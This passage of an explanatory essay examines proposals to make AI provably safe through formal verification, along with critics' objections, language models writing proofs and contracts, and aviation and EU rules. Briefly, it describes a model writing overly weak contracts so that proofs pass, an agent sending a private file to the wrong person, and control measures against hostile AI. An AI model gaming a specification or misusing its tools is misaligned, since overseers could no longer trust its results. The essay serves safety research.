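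The train monitor is a small example. Its world model is the braking equation with its assumed deceleration, its specification is that the train never passes the point, and its certificate is the proof. Engineers already write world models for aircraft controllers by hand. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that this will work for systems that interact with human users or the world economy, so they suggest having AI generate the models. They rank world models by how much safety each could provide. A trained simulator that nobody can inspect ranks near the bottom, a model that human experts have fully audited ranks higher, and one proved to follow from the laws of physics higher still.

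A world model may be wrong, and the guarantee can allow for that. Suppose the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step. An AI proved safe within the model then remains safe for n steps with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)^n

If ε is one in a million and each step takes a second, the formula gives 99.6% for an hour and about 92% for a day, but only about 7% for 30 days. The real system may do much better, because the formula treats every error in the model as a failure. But to reach aviation's target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, ε would have to be about 3 × 10^−13. Nobody could measure a probability that small by experiment, for the same reason that nobody can confirm the target by testing.

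Ammann proposes that each verification of the AI cover a limited period, after which the AI shuts down or enters a safe mode unless it passes verification again. This helps only if each new verification uses fresh evidence about the world model. Otherwise the risk of an error in the world model accumulates.

### Can anyone model enough of the world?

Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, replies in particular to two critics, Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds. One objection is that no model matches the real world. She answers that a model can be sound without being exact. For example, a model that only limits a temperature to below 50 degrees is enough to prove that nothing boils. Astrée's ranges work the same way.

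A sound model may be too cautious to be useful. Suppose a driverless car passes pedestrians a metre away at 50 km/h. With hard braking, it needs about 12 metres to stop. If any pedestrian in the model can step out at any moment, the car can be proved safe only at very low speeds. The proof may succeed if we assume that pedestrians stay on the pavement, but that assumption will sometimes be false. Astrée's designers could remove a false alarm by finding a fact that was always true of the program, but there may be no such fact about pedestrians.

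Ammann cites a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in simulation. The simulation used three extra springs to model the bat's soft rubber, and the robot could beat most people. But she acknowledges that this simplification had no certified error bound, so the example shows that a rough model can be useful but not that it can support a proof.

The disagreement is sharpest in biology. As Ammann summarises him, Dickson holds that predicting whether a virus is dangerous would require simulating the whole human body. She replies that checking whether any of the virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell would be enough. This would also rule out some useful gene therapies, but it would be safe. Hatfield-Dodds calls such modelling "wildly past the state of the art" in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, and Ammann accepts that her full plan is too hard for now.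 In a comment on her reply, Steve Omohundro, another co-author, suggests a simpler safeguard, a DNA-making machine that accepts only sequences on a list approved by a safety board. The machine would not need a model of the body, because experts would already have made the difficult judgement about which sequences are safe.

Dickson also objected that advocates promise a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe replied that the proposal allows specifications to include probabilities of harm, so a guarantee may limit the probability of failure without ruling it out.

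Hatfield-Dodds objects that the proposal's advocates talk about well-understood, closed domains when asked whether it is feasible, but say that current or near-future AI needs rigorous guarantees when asked why it matters. He also says that run-time monitoring would be pointless if anyone believed the guarantee. Line 14 is evidence against this second criticism. Its designers trusted their proof, but the proof assumed that the computer executed the program correctly, and the coded processor checked that assumption in every cycle.

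His first criticism is harder to answer. Ammann agrees that the approach is a poor fit for chatbots and for problems that depend on what individual people do. She recommends it for uses such as electricity grids and supply chains. She argues that securing these would limit the damage a hostile AI could do, which is a more modest aim than proving a general-purpose AI safe.

The largest attempt to put the idea into practice has also become more modest. ARIA, a British government research agency, launched its Safeguarded AI programme under Dalrymple in 2024. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the agency dropped its plan to fund a team to develop specialised AI for the programme because general models were improving faster than expected. Ammann, who now directs the programme, reports in its updated plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that £18 million moved from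 that work to software tools for modelling and proof. Ammann also considers it less likely that countries will agree in time to let powerful AI act only through verified "gatekeepers".

The programme will begin with cybersecurity. In 2025, Dalrymple's favoured demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between power stations, water systems and other infrastructure. A firewall receives data in known formats and can have precise rules, so it already meets the conditions under which formal methods have succeeded. The firewall will be a useful test of the tools, but it won't test the disputed claim that engineers can model a world full of people.

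### Proofs written by machines

The labour needed for proofs is the condition that has changed most. The standard example of a labour-intensive proof is that of seL4, an operating-system kernel (the program that controls a computer's hardware and keeps other programs apart). *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that it took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof to verify 8,700 lines of C. At that rate, a million lines of C would take about 2,300 person-years.

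Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that language models would make proof much cheaper. A small, trusted program checks each proof and rejects incorrect ones, so a model that makes a mistake can try again. Before the results of late 2026, models still needed expert help. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reports that the coding agent Claude Code could complete many complex proof steps on its own but needed an expert to act as its project manager.

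Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) announced that its model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by feeding it huge numbers of varied inputs. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

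EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved a property of 239 small test programs, each of which passes an input to a library. For every input under 64 megabytes, the programs finish normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so no amount of testing could cover them all.

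These proofs are about the compiled code, so unlike Airbus's unit proofs, they do not assume a correct compiler. They still depend on models of the Linux operating system and a RISC-V processor. The same library compiled for another kind of processor would need a new proof.

The seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what its specification requires, while Claude's proofs, like Astrée's, show only that certain errors cannot occur, so the two are not quite comparable. Even so, 123 libraries are far more than experts could have proved by hand in a similar project.

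Proving that a program computes the right answer requires a specification, and language models now attempt to write these too. *Evaluating LLM-Generated ACSL Annotations for Formal Verification* (Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan, 2026) tested three models on adding specifications, called contracts, to 355 C programs, with one attempt per program and no feedback. The contracts were checked with WP, the Frama-C component that Airbus uses. WP proved contracts from simple rule-based tools more reliably than those from the models. But the tools only covered errors such as invalid memory access, whereas the models could also describe what a function should compute.

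Feedback makes a large difference. Wang and Sun (2026), in *From Natural Language to Verified C*, describe a system called VeriGen-C, in which a model writes the code and its contract together and revises them when WP fails. On three sets of programming tasks, the share of solutions that WP proved and that also passed a check against the original request rose as follows:

| Tasks | One attempt | VeriGen-C |
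|---|---|---|
| HumanEval-X | 5.5% | 44.5% |
| FM-Bench | 44.3% | 80.0% |
| LiveCodeBench Lite | 6.5% | 58.7% |

Part of the gain comes from writing code that is easy to prove. One example is a function that returns the first position of a number x in an array, or −1 if x is not there. A version that moves a pointer through the array and returns as soon as it finds x is correct, but the prover runs out of time. Keeping the position in a named variable instead gives the invariant something to refer to, and all 24 proof obligations then succeed. Airbus's coding rules and the restrictions of B0 are also meant to make code easier to prove.

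Checking the contract against the request matters because a model can make a proof easy by writing a contract that requires too little. Suppose the contract for this function said only that if the result is a position, x is at that position and nowhere before it. A function that always returned −1 would satisfy that contract, so the contract must also say that −1 means x is absent. Beg and colleagues likewise found contracts that were trivially true. VeriGen-C relies on a language model for part of its check, so the check is less trustworthy than the proof.

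Automating the proofs therefore leaves the specification as the main work and the main risk. On Line 14, interactive proof took 7.1 person-months. Automating all of it would have saved that time, but RATP's 400 criticisms of the specifications would still have needed people who understood the railway. Ammann makes a similar point in the plan for ARIA. As machines take over the proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, so the programme is also funding tools that help people review them.

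All these results concern ordinary programs, whoever wrote them. They don't show how the model that wrote a program or its proof will behave. Claude can prove that a library never crashes, but an agent built on Claude could still use that library to send a private file to the wrong person.

### What regulators ask for

Aviation has moved furthest towards rules for learned systems, but its proposals do not require proof. On 10 November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a first set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply this general framework to the rules for each area of aviation.

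In June 2026, EASA (2026) also released a draft extending its technical guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and to advanced automation, where the human user may be elsewhere or absent. Comments on the draft closed on 12 August.

In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) says an applicant must show that the system works safely and reliably within its declared operating domain. The evidence it expects includes requirements, verification, robustness tests, representative data and monitoring in service. The paper doesn't mention formal proof, though such proof could contribute to the verification, as EASA's study with Collins Aerospace suggested.

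EASA suggests that an AI tool may not need tool qualification if something else fully and independently verifies its output. A proof checker does this for a model that writes proofs, so the model might not need qualification, but people would still have to review any specification it wrote.

The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE have been drafting a joint standard for machine learning in aviation, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. Its role would resemble that of DO-178C for conventional software.

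The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, doesn't require proof either. EASA wrote its specifications in response to Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act, which sets requirements for high-risk systems, including risk management, suitable data, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Developers can try to meet these requirements with tests and documents.

A customer could require formal proof without waiting for a new law. A railway that wants a neural network to drive its trains could specify a formally proved monitor in its tender, as RATP required the B method for Line 14. The monitor would be conventional software, so suppliers could develop it under the existing railway standard.
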